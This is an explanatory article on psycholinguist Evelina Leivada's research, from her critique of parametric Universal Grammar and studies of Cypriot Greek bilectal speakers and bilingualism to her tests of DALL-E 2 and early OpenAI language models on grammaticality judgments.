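# Evelina Leivada: from biolinguistics and bilingualism to testing AI language models

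## Who is Evelina Leivada, and what did she work on as a biolinguist?

Evelina Leivada is a psycholinguist at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. She studies how people acquire and process language, especially people who grow up with two languages or with a dialect alongside a standard language. Readers outside linguistics are more likely to know her for the experiments she began in 2022 on whether AI systems such as ChatGPT understand language. Her earlier work was about how much of grammar children already have before they hear any language.

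Leivada holds a permanent research professorship from ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies, a foundation the Catalan government set up to recruit researchers and place them in universities and institutes across Catalonia. The dates below come from her *curriculum vitae* (2025).

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | BA in Mediterranean Studies, major in linguistics | University of the Aegean |
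| 2011 | BA in English Language | University of Cyprus |
| 2012 | MA in Cognitive Science and Language | Universitat de Barcelona and four other Catalan universities |
| 2011–2015 | Doctoral researcher, PhD in 2015 | Universitat de Barcelona |
| 2016–2017 | Teaching fellow | Cyprus University of Technology |
| 2017 | Teaching and research fellow | University of Cyprus |
| 2017–2019 | Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellow | UiT The Arctic University of Norway, Tromsø |
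| 2020–2022 | Ramón y Cajal senior research fellow | Universitat Rovira i Virgili, Tarragona |
| Since January 2023 | ICREA research professor | Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona |
| Since December 2025 | Director, Center for Theoretical Linguistics | Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona |

Leivada has also worked on the journal *Biolinguistics* during nearly all of these jobs. She began helping its editor with editing and formatting in 2009, while she was an undergraduate in Cyprus, and continued until 2018. Since 2019 she has been its associate editor for psycholinguistics. The journal is free for both readers and authors. Her own papers in it include two on language models.

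### The ideas she started from

Biolinguistics is the study of language as a biological capacity of the human species. In *From Comparative Languistics to Comparative (Bio)linguistics*, Leivada (2014) repeats the field's five questions: what knowledge of language is, how people acquire it, how they use it, how the brain implements it, and how it emerged in the species. She also complains that many linguists say they are interested in these questions but then go back to describing the details of particular grammars.

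Universal Grammar is the inborn capacity for language that generative linguists, the school Noam Chomsky founded, attribute to all humans. Their stock example is that English-speaking children turn "The man who is tall is happy" into the question "Is the man who is tall happy?" A simpler rule, moving the first "is" to the front, would give "Is the man who tall is happy?" Generative linguists infer that children are born ready to look for phrases and never try the simpler rule.

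An inborn grammar has to allow for differences between languages, though. In 1981 Chomsky proposed the parameter, a switch in Universal Grammar whose setting differs between languages. For example, an Italian speaker can say just "parla" for "she speaks", while an English speaker has to include the pronoun. On this account, Italian and English children start with the same switch and set it in opposite ways.

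Much of the evidence for such claims comes from acceptability judgments, in which speakers say whether a sentence sounds right in their language. Acceptability differs from grammaticality, which is whether the sentence conforms to the grammar. For example, "More people have been to Paris than I have" sounds fine to many people at first, but it is ill-formed, which becomes clear when you try to say what it means. Leivada later asked large language models, the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT, for the same kind of judgment. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and developers usually train them further to answer requests.

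### A thesis against parameters

Leivada wrote her doctorate under Cedric Boeckx and Joana Rosselló, and the university's repository catalogues it under the name Evangelia Leivada. In *The Nature and Limits of Variation across Languages and Pathologies*, Leivada (2015) argued against treating variation between languages as a matter of syntactic parameters. As evidence, she used a program to analyze semi-automatically how parameters depend on one another in two noun-phrase datasets covering 32 contemporary and 5 ancient languages.

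Boeckx was already a declared opponent of parameters. In a blog post titled *Parameters, anyone?*, Boeckx (2013) announced that the debate was over and that parameters in the classical sense were gone. He wrote that the tidy tree diagrams in textbooks look more like the Tokyo subway map once somebody fills them in, and he promised to report on work with his student Leivada that had turned up more such maps than they had imagined. One commenter disagreed, arguing that parameters would stay until someone produced an acceptable alternative, and the debate was at roughly the same point nine years later.

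Understanding the subway map requires distinguishing between *setting* a parameter and its *settability*. Setting it means choosing its value from what the child hears. Settability means whether the question comes up at all. In a language without grammatical gender, such as Finnish, a child never has to work out whether adjectives agree with nouns in gender. That question can be considered irrelevant, or its answer can be considered fixed in advance at "no". Linguists who draw up tables of parameters write a zero in both cases, as Longobardi (2018) explains in *Principles, Parameters, and Schemata*.

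This dependence made the theory attractive. If an early answer rules out many later questions, the child has far less to work out. In a well-known tree by the linguist Mark Baker, each question can be reached by only one route. The first question is whether the language is polysynthetic, meaning that it packs into one verb what other languages spread over a sentence. A child learning Warlpiri, an Australian language, answers yes and then only has to settle whether adjectives behave like nouns or like verbs. A child learning Spanish answers no and has five more questions to answer, the last being whether subjects can be dropped.

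Boeckx and Leivada (2013), in *Entangled Parametric Hierarchies*, asked whether that neatness holds in a larger dataset. They took a table of 63 yes-or-no parameters for the noun phrase, published by Giuseppe Longobardi and Cristina Guardiano in 2009, and dropped one whose stated conditions clashed with the values some languages had. That left 62 parameters in 28 languages, 23 contemporary and 5 ancient. Sixteen of the parameters are independent and come up in every language, while the other 46 depend on the settings of others.

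Parameter 57 is an example of this dependence. It concerns, roughly, whether a possessive such as "my" takes on features of the noun beside it, as Italian "mio" and "mia" do. The child may set it only if at least one of four conditions holds. The simplest is that parameter 34 is plus. The second is that parameter 33 is plus, and 33 comes up only if 32 is plus. The other two depend on parameter 35, which requires that parameters 1, 2, 5 and 6 all be plus and that one of the first two conditions hold. All four conditions hold in Italian and two hold in French. Only the first holds in Basque, where the second fails because 33 comes up but is set to minus. None holds in English, so a child learning English never sets parameter 57.

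Boeckx and Leivada wrote out every such condition in full, down to the independent parameters, and used a Java program to check whether each was true or false for each language. The number of parameters a child has to set turned out to vary widely. Grico, a variety of Greek spoken in southern Italy, has 58 settable parameters and Latin only 36, or 42 and 20 counting only dependent ones. The routes also differ, with Arabic reaching parameter 49 through a single earlier setting, while one route in Salentino, a dialect spoken in the heel of Italy, goes through nine. For parameter 56, more than a third of the routes the system allows occur in none of the 28 languages, and some routes to parameter 62 cannot occur in any language because they require contradictory values.

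From this they drew five objections to a Universal Grammar that comes with parameters built in:

- *Setability*: the number and length of the routes to one parameter vary from language to language, and one language can have several.
- *Uniformity*: Universal Grammar is supposed to be the same in everyone, yet an Italian child has four ways into parameter 57 and a Basque child has one.
- *Fixity*: a defender might say that all children start with four ways and some close, but they close only as the child sets other parameters, and then the supposedly fixed endowment changes during learning.
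- *Overproduction*: the system contains routes that no language uses.
- *Optimality*: an inborn aid to learning should not be this wasteful, and every added language makes it worse.

The uniformity and fixity objections seem answerable, because the conditions on parameter 57 are the same for every child, and only which of them are met varies with the surrounding language. The objections about overproduction and waste are harder to answer. Boeckx and Leivada had tested only one table, but they reasonably guessed that any theory with interlocking parameters would have the same trouble, since their program processes only logical formulas and uses no information about noun phrases.

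### Languages and disorders

The other half of the thesis compares variation across languages with variation across cognitive disorders. Leivada described the grammars of people with aphasia, Specific Language Impairment, Down syndrome, autism and schizophrenia, and concluded that the two kinds of variation occur in the same parts of language. Both belong to what biolinguists call externalization, the part of the language faculty that turns a structure into sound or sign, while the core operations that build the structure do not vary.

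Her 2014 article describes some of the evidence, much of it from a workshop she helped to organise in Barcelona. Greek-speaking adults with aphasia, adults with schizophrenia and children with Specific Language Impairment made similar errors when naming pictures: "make a house" for "build", or "tool" for "hammer". They could not find the word but could still put a phrase together. Leivada wrote that many disorders affect endings and sounds, but that nobody has found a group of patients who negate a sentence by moving its third element to the front, or who do anything else that no healthy grammar permits. The lack of such cases is good evidence only if researchers have searched for them thoroughly. Still, if languages and disorders do vary only at the surface, a theory that places the differences between languages deep in the syntax is wrong about where they lie.

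### Trillions of failed attempts

Leivada returned to parameters in 2022 with Elliot Murphy, a neuroscientist and linguist in Houston who also became a co-author on her AI papers. The 2013 program was given its routes in advance. In *A demonstration of the uncomputability of parametric models of language acquisition*, Leivada and Murphy (2022) asked how much work a child would have to do to check them.

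They made two assumptions. The child must check every route to a parameter, because routes open at different times. And the child remembers only the route it has just checked, an assumption common in earlier models of parameter setting. So it may go back to an old route without noticing. With three routes there are 3! = 6 orders that cover all of them, and 6 sequences, such as A-B-A, that repeat one. Success at the first attempt therefore has a probability of one half. In general there are n! good orders for n routes, and the number of sequences that end in a single repetition is the sum, for k from 3 to n, of

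n · (n − 1) · … · (n − (k − 2)) · (k − 2).

A parameter with four routes has 24 good orders and 60 bad ones, and a parameter with five has 120 good orders and 500 bad ones. In the 2009 table, 21 parameters have three or more routes. The probabilities of getting each one right first time multiply, so by the fifth of these parameters the chance of having got them all right is below 2 per cent.

The worst case has 36 routes. If the child makes 36 picks and can choose any route except the one it is on, there are 36 · 35³⁵ possible sequences, of which 36! succeed. Leivada and Murphy calculate that the child should expect more than 106 trillion failures before the first success. At one second per attempt, that would take over three million years for one parameter. In a newer table, with 94 parameters and 58 languages, the worst case has 41 routes and the expected number of failures exceeds 14 quadrillion.

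These figures describe a child who picks the next route at random. A child who went through the routes in a fixed order would need to remember only its current place, which the model allows, and would finish after 36 checks. Even starting again after every one of the 62 settings would take only 2,232 checks. A fixed order therefore seems to get round the problem, although Leivada and Murphy write that no learning strategy can. The calculation shows only that a learner with almost no memory and no fixed order could not use these networks.

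Leivada and Murphy answered two reviewers' objections in the published paper. One reviewer noted that nobody had designed the tables to model learning, so writing down the same dependencies another way might give different results. Leivada and Murphy agreed, but replied that these were the best inventories available. The other asked what would go wrong if the child ignored the dependencies and set whatever parameters it could. They conceded that this might avoid the problem, but said it would lose the shortcut that made parameters attractive in the first place. Their results count against a long list of interlocking parameters in the infant's mind, but they stress that the results provide no evidence against Universal Grammar itself.

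Her thesis had already sketched a way to acquire a grammar without parameters, and the 2022 paper proposes a sequence of seven processes. The child cuts the stream of speech or sign into units, starts with the simplest sentences, guesses rules from audible or visible cues, generalises cautiously, applies each rule to the smallest stretch first, counts exceptions, and lets specific rules override general ones. Most of these ideas come from other researchers. The most exact is the Tolerance Principle, which says that a rule covering N items holds only if it has fewer exceptions than N divided by the natural logarithm of N. A rule covering 100 verbs could have up to 21 exceptions.

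### The reply from the other side

The most interesting reply came from Longobardi, co-author of the table that Boeckx and Leivada had criticised. He accepted their objection, writing that they had argued forcefully that a realistic set of parameters makes an implausible model of acquisition. He added that in an enlarged table of 91 parameters and 50 languages, 44.9 per cent of the cells hold a zero, marking parameters that a child born with the full list would carry for life without using.

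However, he still defended parameters as a way to describe languages. His 91 parameters account for at least 200 observable differences, so each one explains more than two on average. A computer program given only the parameter values also grouped the languages into a family tree that nearly matches the one historical linguists built from vocabulary, with Bulgarian and Farsi slightly out of place. Such a close match would be unlikely if the parameters reflected nothing real. He also saw the dependencies between parameters as useful, because they reduce the number of possible grammars. Thirty independent parameters with two settings each would allow about a billion grammars, but the dependencies among the first thirty in his table cut that to fewer than 525,000.

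His remedy was to replace the list in the infant's mind with nine general question forms, or schemata. One is whether a language's grammar makes some feature of meaning obligatory, as English does with definiteness ("a" or "the") and Latin does not. The child builds a particular parameter only when something in the language requires it.

In *Syntactic diversity and language learnability* (2020), Crisma, Guardiano and Longobardi then tried to show that a child could answer the questions. Their list of questions sets 94 parameters in 69 languages using only sentences a child might hear, without corrections or judgments about what is wrong. In this procedure, which doesn't require an inborn list of parameters, the child sets only the plus values, and everything else stays in its default state.

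So Leivada's best-placed critics had come to agree with the claim she cared about most before the 2022 paper appeared. They still disagree with her about how much structure remains once the list is gone. Longobardi keeps his schemata, while Leivada and two colleagues proposed reducing Universal Grammar to operations alone in a 2017 paper on Cypriot Greek, *Functionally Equivalent Variants in a Non-standard Variety*. Neither side has a working learner that could settle the disagreement. Crisma and colleagues say they do not present a full learning algorithm, and Leivada and Murphy describe their seven processes as a general outline.

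## What did she find out about dialect speakers and bilinguals?

Leivada and two colleagues made their 2017 proposal to reduce Universal Grammar to operations alone in a paper about how people talk in Cyprus. Greek-speaking children there use Cypriot Greek at home and encounter Standard Modern Greek at school, in the media and in official writing. Cypriot Greek has no official spelling, and some Cypriots call it just an accent, although people from Greece generally can't understand it. Linguists call people who grow up with two such closely related varieties bilectal speakers. Leivada studied bilectal speakers with the Cyprus Acquisition Team, a research group at the University of Cyprus, often alongside Kleanthes Grohmann and Maria Kambanaros.

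### Two places for a pronoun

The two varieties differ in where a short object pronoun, such as "it", goes in a plain statement.

| Variety | Sentence | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cypriot Greek | *thelo to* | want-I it | I want it |
| Standard Modern Greek | *to thelo* | it want-I | I want it |

In both varieties, the pronoun comes after the verb in commands and before it in negative sentences, so only plain statements show which pattern a speaker is following.

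*Bilectal Investigations of Grammar* (Grohmann, Pavlou and colleagues, 2024) brings together the team's work on this pronoun. In one experiment, children saw a picture of a mother combing a girl's hair and had to finish the sentence "The girl is beautiful because her mommy …". Three- and four-year-olds always put the pronoun after the verb, as Cypriot adults did. But of 24 five-year-olds, ten mostly put it after the verb, ten mostly put it before, and four mixed the two. In a later sample of 431 children aged two to nine, this variation started at around five and lasted about two years. Children start school at around five, so the team suspects that hearing Standard Greek in the classroom influences where they put the pronoun.

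For *Functionally Equivalent Variants in a Non-standard Variety*, Leivada, Elena Papadopoulou and Natalia Pavlou looked at whether adults mix the patterns too. They used recordings because dialect speakers sometimes reject a form as wrong and then use it themselves. Five women aged 21 to 57 each chatted for about half an hour with two researchers they knew. Among the 4,818 utterances, the pronoun came after the verb 363 times and before it 62 times, or about one time in seven. The speakers also mixed Cypriot and Standard sounds, and Cypriot and Standard endings for "little". The oldest woman used both pronoun positions in one breath:

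*ta valan chame, ekaman ta yali*
them put-they there, made-they them glass
"They put them there, they cleaned them."

Leivada and her colleagues call such pairs functionally equivalent variants, meaning two forms that have the same function but cannot appear together. They argued that each woman had a single grammar with elements of both varieties. In their view, the women were not switching between two languages, because the changes served no purpose in the conversation. That is a problem for a theory in which a child sets each parameter to one value. Tying parameters to individual words doesn't solve it, because speakers alternated even with the same word. A Universal Grammar made up only of operations would allow both orders. The three also argued that if recordings can provide evidence against part of Universal Grammar, critics are wrong to call the theory unfalsifiable.

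The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The two researchers produced 2,610 of the 4,818 utterances, more than half, and Papadopoulou and Pavlou took part in the recordings. The count also includes some subordinate clauses, where Cypriot Greek itself allows either order.

A later project by Constantina Fotiou, which Grohmann and colleagues also report, counted only main clauses in the speech of 30 Cypriots. In an interview in Cypriot Greek, they put the pronoun before the verb 3 per cent of the time. When Fotiou asked them to retell a Charlie Chaplin scene in Standard Greek, they did so 91 per cent of the time. They seem more likely to have two grammars and sometimes slip than to have one mixed grammar. The linguist Charles Yang, whom the 2017 paper quotes, had already argued that adults may keep more than one value of a parameter. So the recordings are good evidence against the idea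 that a child sets each parameter once and for all, but not against every theory that uses parameters.

Knowing both varieties doesn't make people good at telling them apart, either. In *The Influence of Bilectalism and Non-standardization*, Leivada, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2017) asked 361 people whether each of 45 written sentences was Standard Greek. The participants were 100 monolinguals from Greece, 100 Cypriots, another 61 Cypriots who had lived in Greece for over a year, and 100 bilinguals who spoke Greek and another language, most often Swedish, German or Norwegian. Thirty of the sentences contained one Cypriot feature. For example, *pissa* means chewing gum in Cyprus but tar in Greece, so a sentence in which it can only mean chewing gum is Cypriot.

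The Cypriots who had not lived in Greece made the most errors, and on syntax they did little better than guessing. They also labelled more of the purely standard sentences as dialect than the monolinguals or bilinguals did, which the team attributed to these speakers' insecurity about their own Greek. The team attributed the errors to the closeness of the two varieties and the lack of an official standard for Cypriot Greek, rather than to growing up with two languages, because the bilinguals did better.

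That inference doesn't fully follow, because the task was not equally hard for everyone. A Cypriot has to sort two familiar forms, whereas the Cypriot form is foreign to a Greek-Swedish bilingual. People who speak two closely related languages that each have an official standard, such as Danish and Norwegian, would make a better comparison.

### Adjective order

From 2017 to 2019 Leivada ran an EU-funded project in Tromsø called "Disentangling Variation". UiT's project page lists Marit Westergaard, a linguist at the same university, as the supervisor. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the plan was to compare how monolingual, bilingual and bilectal speakers handle word order, adjective order and grammatical illusions, and to find out whether any kind of bilingualism makes these easier to process. The project tested more than 600 people, according to its CORDIS report.

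English speakers say "a big black bag", not "a black big bag", and many other languages have a similar preference. Linguists in the cartographic school, who draw detailed maps of sentence structure, explain this by a ranking of adjectives inside Universal Grammar. Opinion comes first, followed by size, shape, colour and nationality, with material closest to the noun. Speakers should break this ranking only for a special reason, such as to draw a contrast, as in "the BLUE big book, not the green one".

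In *Universal linguistic hierarchies are not innately wired. Evidence from multiple adjectives* (2019), Leivada and Westergaard tested this on 140 monolingual Greek speakers and 30 Greek Cypriots. Participants judged sentences with adjective pairs that combined size with nationality, shape with colour, or opinion with material. For example, "I saw a square black table" follows the ranking, while "I got a woollen beautiful dress" breaks it. Participants pressed a key for "correct", "neither correct nor wrong" or "wrong", and a program timed their responses.

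For all three, both groups most often judged the reversed order "correct". The same people rejected nearly all the control sentences with a real word-order error, such as "The little boy ate the all candies". They also took no longer to judge the reversed adjectives, which suggests that they were not imagining a special context to make them acceptable.

Order did make some difference, though. The monolinguals rated phrases like "woollen beautiful dress" clearly lower. The effect was weaker for size and nationality, and just missed the strict threshold of 0.0033 (p = 0.004, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about four times in a thousand). Reversing shape and colour had no detectable effect. So people mind a reversal more when the two adjectives are further apart in the ranking.

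The ranking predicts this, but Leivada and Westergaard point out that subjectivity does too, since people can disagree about whether a dress is beautiful but hardly about whether it is wool. They conclude that adjective order reflects preferences rather than an inborn rule, and again say that this is no argument against Universal Grammar. The case against a hard rule is strong. Their further claim that no single normal order exists is less secure, because a three-point scale can easily miss a mild preference. They acknowledge that people who see the two orders side by side do prefer one.

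### More people have been to Paris than I have

"More people have been to Paris than I have" is a grammatical illusion, an ill-formed sentence that sounds fine at first. It begins by comparing numbers of people, so the second half should supply another group to count, as in the odd but well-formed "More people have been to Paris than koalas have". "I" is only one person, so there is no second group. "Than I have" would suit a comparison of trips, as in "She has been to Paris more often than I have". Each half is familiar, and listeners accept the whole sentence without checking that the halves fit together.

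In *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* (2021), Leivada, Mitrofanova and Westergaard gave 138 monolinguals and 138 bilinguals ten Greek sentences of this kind, mixed with twenty control sentences. The bilinguals had grown up in Greece speaking only Greek, had moved abroad as adults, mostly to Scandinavia, Britain or Germany, and had lived there for at least four years. For the illusions, only the answer "wrong" counted as correct.

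| Group | Illusions rejected | Control sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Monolinguals | 39% | 83% |
| All bilinguals | 56% | 84% |
| Bilinguals, up to 7 years abroad | 62% | 86% |
| Bilinguals, more than 7 years abroad | 49% | 82% |

The bilinguals were better at catching the illusions but slower overall, including on the control sentences. The researchers suggest that holding back one language while using another sharpens attention but slows responses. After many years abroad, the switching becomes automatic, so both effects shrink.

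The gap of 17 percentage points is large, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers matched the groups for age, gender and education, but people who emigrate may differ from people who stay in other ways that affect how carefully they read. The decline after seven years is also hard to interpret, because the long-stay group was on average 11 years older than the short-stay group and the accuracy comparison did not adjust for age.

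The title overstates what the experiment measured. "Manipulative" is a term from research on linguistic illusions, where it describes wording that steers a listener towards the wrong interpretation. Most readers will think of propaganda, advertising or fraud, but the participants only judged isolated sentences about things like who had been to London. Leivada and colleagues say they did not test whether the effect extends to manipulative discourse more broadly. A more accurate title would have said that Greek emigrants were better than Greeks at home at rejecting one kind of faulty comparison.

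### Does bilingualism improve thinking?

The study belongs to a long dispute over the "bilingual advantage", the claim that using two languages trains mental control. Bilinguals constantly have to hold one language back, and proponents argue that this practice helps with other tasks that involve ignoring distractions or switching attention. *Does language dominance affect cognitive performance in bilinguals?* describes the psychologist Ellen Bialystok's version of the claim, which concerns judging sentences. "Why is the cat barking so loudly?" is grammatical, but to recognize this a child has to ignore the fact that cats don't bark. Bialystok reported that bilingual children were better at this than monolingual children.

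Other results, however, show disadvantages for bilinguals, who tend to name pictures more slowly, list fewer words in a category and have words stuck on the tip of the tongue more often. Some experiments on mental control show no difference between bilinguals and monolinguals.

Leivada approached the dispute mainly through reviews, two of them with Vittoria Dentella and Camilla Masullo of the Universitat Rovira i Virgili. In *73% of the observed bilingual (dis)advantageous effects on cognition*, Masullo, Dentella and Leivada (2023) attributed that share of the effects to sociolinguistic factors, such as a language's prestige and its speakers' wealth. They worried that researchers were crediting or blaming bilingualism for the effects of social circumstances. The worry is reasonable, because if the bilinguals in a study are also richer than the monolinguals, a higher score is weak evidence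 that bilingualism helped. But a review of published studies cannot show what caused the effects in them, so the 73 per cent is best read as a description of the literature.

In *Bilingual disadvantages are systematically compensated by bilingual advantages across tasks and populations*, Dentella, Masullo and Leivada (2024) analysed 39 studies found by searching for "bilingual disadvantage". Fewer than half reported only disadvantages. Across all 39 studies, they found strong evidence that bilingualism has effects but no evidence that advantages and disadvantages differ in frequency. Two other research teams' datasets gave the same result. Dentella and colleagues call this a zero-sum game and propose that the advantages and disadvantages are parts of the same trade-off.

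The count alone does not establish a trade-off, because a balance across 39 studies could arise even if no individual's better attention came with slower word-finding. To show a trade-off, researchers would have to measure both in the same people and find that those with the largest gains in attention also had the most slowing in word-finding.

The theory is also hard to refute. In the 2021 version, any disadvantage implies an advantage somewhere else, but finding it may require the right task and sentences. If an experiment finds no advantage, a defender can always say that it used the wrong task. Leivada defended Universal Grammar in 2017 by arguing that data could count against it, and the trade-off theory doesn't yet meet that standard as clearly.

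Her position has opponents on both sides. Some meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find a disadvantage for bilinguals and no advantage to offset it. Supporters of a bilingual advantage have evidence that social differences do not easily explain. *Longitudinal effects of bilingualism on dual-tasking* matched native Swedish monolinguals and bilinguals on age, gender, education and a measure of reasoning. The bilinguals still did better at handling two tasks at once, although the benefit did not show up over the long term. Some claims of an advantage are modest, such as the one in *Multilingualism is associated with small task-specific advantages in cognitive performance*, a study of older adults.

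The distance between a bilingual's two languages has not so far explained why the experiments disagree. Two close varieties, such as those in Cyprus, might demand more or less mental control than Greek and Norwegian do. But Leivada, Kelly-Iturriaga and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence, from brain measurements to behaviour, and called the role of language distance "unpredictable" in their title. They sorted earlier findings on mental control into groups that included trade-offs and null results, and noted that being bilingual is not enough on its own to produce an effect. Leivada's CV also lists a preprint on 50,000 linguistic profiles, which found only "sparse evidence" that distance matters.

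### Judging sentences, comparing groups

Apart from the recordings, the children's picture task and the reviews, these studies use the same method. People read carefully built sentences one at a time and judge each one, and the researchers compare the answers of different groups. Both Tromsø experiments had two control sentences for every test sentence, half of all the sentences were ones that people would normally accept, and participants could not go back to change an answer. In the illusion study, bilinguals and monolinguals did equally well on the controls, so poor Greek or random key-pressing is unlikely to explain the gap between them on the illusions.

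Judgments also depend on how people understand the question. Leivada and Westergaard told participants to say how a sentence sounded to them, not whether a grammar book would allow it. Even so, some people find the exercise strange. *Functionally Equivalent Variants in a Non-standard Variety* repeats a story from Bob Matthews, who did fieldwork on Catalan dialects in the Pyrenees as a graduate student. Villagers who could not read spoke the language fluently, but he struggled to get them to give even the plurals of some nouns, while people with a few years of school answered easily. A judgment task therefore tests both people's knowledge of a language and their ability to examine it, and two groups may differ in either.

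## How did she come to test AI systems, and with whom?

Leivada does not seem to have published an account of why she began testing AI, so the best guide is the dates of her papers and grants. She came closest to stating a motive in a short note in ICREA's research report, where she wrote that most AI applications depend on understanding commands in ordinary language, which makes it vital to know the limits of that understanding. But she wrote this after her first large experiment, so it may not be why she began.

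Judging by the dates, Leivada seems to have come to AI through an older argument about how children learn grammar, working with Elliot Murphy, her co-author on the uncomputability paper. Murphy works in the neurosurgery department of the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston. Her CV lists joint papers from 2021, when they wrote about ambiguous and misused terms in linguistics. Their first piece on machine learning came out in June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT.

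### Strings and structures

That piece was a one-page letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) answering *One model for the learning of language*, a paper by Yuan Yang, a computer scientist, and Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley. The paper described a program, not a large language model, that received example strings and searched for a small set of instructions that would generate them, using simple operations such as taking the first item of a list or joining two lists. Yang and Piantadosi reported that it could learn important pieces of natural language without any inborn knowledge of grammar.

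Murphy and Leivada, in *A model for learning strings is not a model of language*, objected that a language consists of structures. In Chomsky's theory, the basic operation of syntax, Merge, combines two items into an unordered set, whereas Yang and Piantadosi's operation puts one item after the other. Murphy and Leivada added that children hear false starts and mistakes, and that some children hear two languages without being told which sentence belongs to which. They also argued that a model without meaning is not a model of human language.

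In *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, Piantadosi and Yang (2022) answered that the program receives strings but infers structure from them. Some of the grammars it builds are context-free, meaning they can nest one phrase inside another. Piantadosi and Yang also pointed out that their model allowed for noise and had reached the highest possible score on the fragment of English for which Murphy and Leivada's letter described only "moderate success".

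Piantadosi and Yang were right about structure, since a program that builds nested grammars has learned more than word order. The objection about meaning is stronger. They replied that leaving meaning out made the learning problem harder, so success was more impressive. That supports their claim that grammatical patterns are learnable, but it doesn't explain how a child connects those patterns with what sentences mean.

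### Forty sets of prompts for DALL-E 2

Within months Leivada and Murphy were testing a commercial system, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University. Marcus had published work in the 1990s on how children learn language, and later became a prominent critic of the claims made for AI. He and two colleagues had already tried fourteen prompts on DALL-E 2 for *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022). They found the system's pictures extremely impressive but its handling of complex requests less so.

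Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) made the test more systematic. Their paper appeared in a journal the following year as *DALL·E 2 fails to reliably capture common syntactic processes*. They tested eight grammatical phenomena: reflexives and pronouns ("himself" and "him"), passives, word order, coordination, comparatives, negation, ellipsis and ambiguity. For each, they wrote five prompts or pairs of prompts, took the first images DALL-E 2 returned, and recorded what share matched the wording. For "A tall woman without a handbag", every image showed a handbag, so the score was zero.

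About 30 per cent of the images matched their prompts, averaged over all forty sets. Passives scored lowest, at 5 per cent, and ambiguous sentences highest, at 50 per cent. Scores also varied a lot between prompts that tested the same phenomenon. DALL-E 2 scored 75 per cent on a plate with more peas than carrots but zero on a bowl with more cucumbers than strawberries, although the grammar is the same. It may have drawn the kind of bowl that was most common in its training data.

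The researchers judged the images themselves and marked some of them harshly. They failed every picture for "The plate was broken by the woman" because none showed a woman. But speakers often use a passive to keep the person in the background, and a human illustrator might also have drawn just the plate. The paper compares DALL-E 2 with young children, but no children took part, and the evidence about them comes from earlier studies that used other tasks.

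Leivada and her co-authors acknowledged that it is unclear how many matching images should count as success, and said they were more interested in the types of error than in the exact rates. They still concluded that the failures reflected a qualitative difference between human language and current AI. Forty sets of prompts given to one system cannot establish such a difference. The weakness was real, though, and it persisted after DALL-E 2. Marcus and Davis, who wrote the book *Rebooting AI* together, later cited other researchers' tests, which found that DALL-E 3 had trouble with relations, numbers and some negation.

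### Three language models and eighty people

Leivada had two new collaborators on the next study, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther, a psychologist at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. Leivada had used a grant from the Universitat Rovira i Virgili and the European Commission to hire Dentella as a doctoral student in Tarragona from 2021 to 2024. Dentella, who later moved to the University of Pavia, was also working with her on bilingualism at the time. Dentella and Leivada designed the experiment, Dentella ran it, Günther analysed the data, and all three wrote the paper.

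Dentella, Günther and Leivada were responding to claims that language models could serve as theories of human language. Piantadosi had made the strongest of these claims in a 2023 paper, *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language*. The three researchers reasoned that a model that has learned the rules of English should be able to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones and give the same answer each time. They tested this in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), using the method Leivada knew from her work with bilinguals.

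They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, all of which OpenAI has since replaced. The first two belonged to the GPT-3 family. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide further training.

The sentences covered eight phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each:

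- *plural attraction*, where a nearby plural noun pulls the verb into the wrong form, as in "The key to the cabinets are here"
- *anaphora*, the use of words like "themselves"
- *centre embedding*, one clause inside another inside another
- *comparatives* of the "More people have been to Paris than I have" type
- *intrusive resumption*, a superfluous pronoun, as in "the man that I met him"
- *negative polarity items*, words like "ever" that need a negative or a question
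- *order of adjectives*
- *order of adverbs*

The researchers asked each model, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", followed by the sentence. Each model judged all 80 sentences ten times in random order, giving 800 answers. The human group consisted of 80 native English speakers recruited online. Each person judged the ten sentences for one phenomenon, also ten times each, by pressing C for correct or N for not correct. The researchers excluded another 14 people who failed attention checks such as "Red is new door the".

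One of the ungrammatical sentences is "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman was ...". Its three nouns "trophy", "athlete" and "restaurant" each need a verb, but "athlete" doesn't have one. Adding "won" after "spokesman" repairs the sentence. The right answer to the prompt is therefore "no", and a model that answered "yes" seven times out of ten would score 30 per cent.

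The table gives the results for the three models. The last two columns follow from the overall figures, because half of the sentences were grammatical.

| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

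Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. text-davinci-003 scored best on grammatical sentences because it answered "yes" to almost everything, including most of the ungrammatical sentences. The models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences only for plural attraction. People and models did not differ significantly on the grammatical sentences, but people were far better at rejecting the ungrammatical ones.

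Dentella and colleagues measured stability by counting oscillations, which are answers that differ from the previous answer to the same sentence, and deviations, which are answers that go against the majority of the ten. Five times "yes" followed by five times "no" makes one oscillation and five deviations, while strict alternation makes nine oscillations and five deviations. The models changed their answer about 22 per cent of the time and averaged 1.84 deviations per sentence. People were more stable than the models on the ungrammatical sentences. They also became more stable and more accurate as the sentences were repeated, which the models generally did not.

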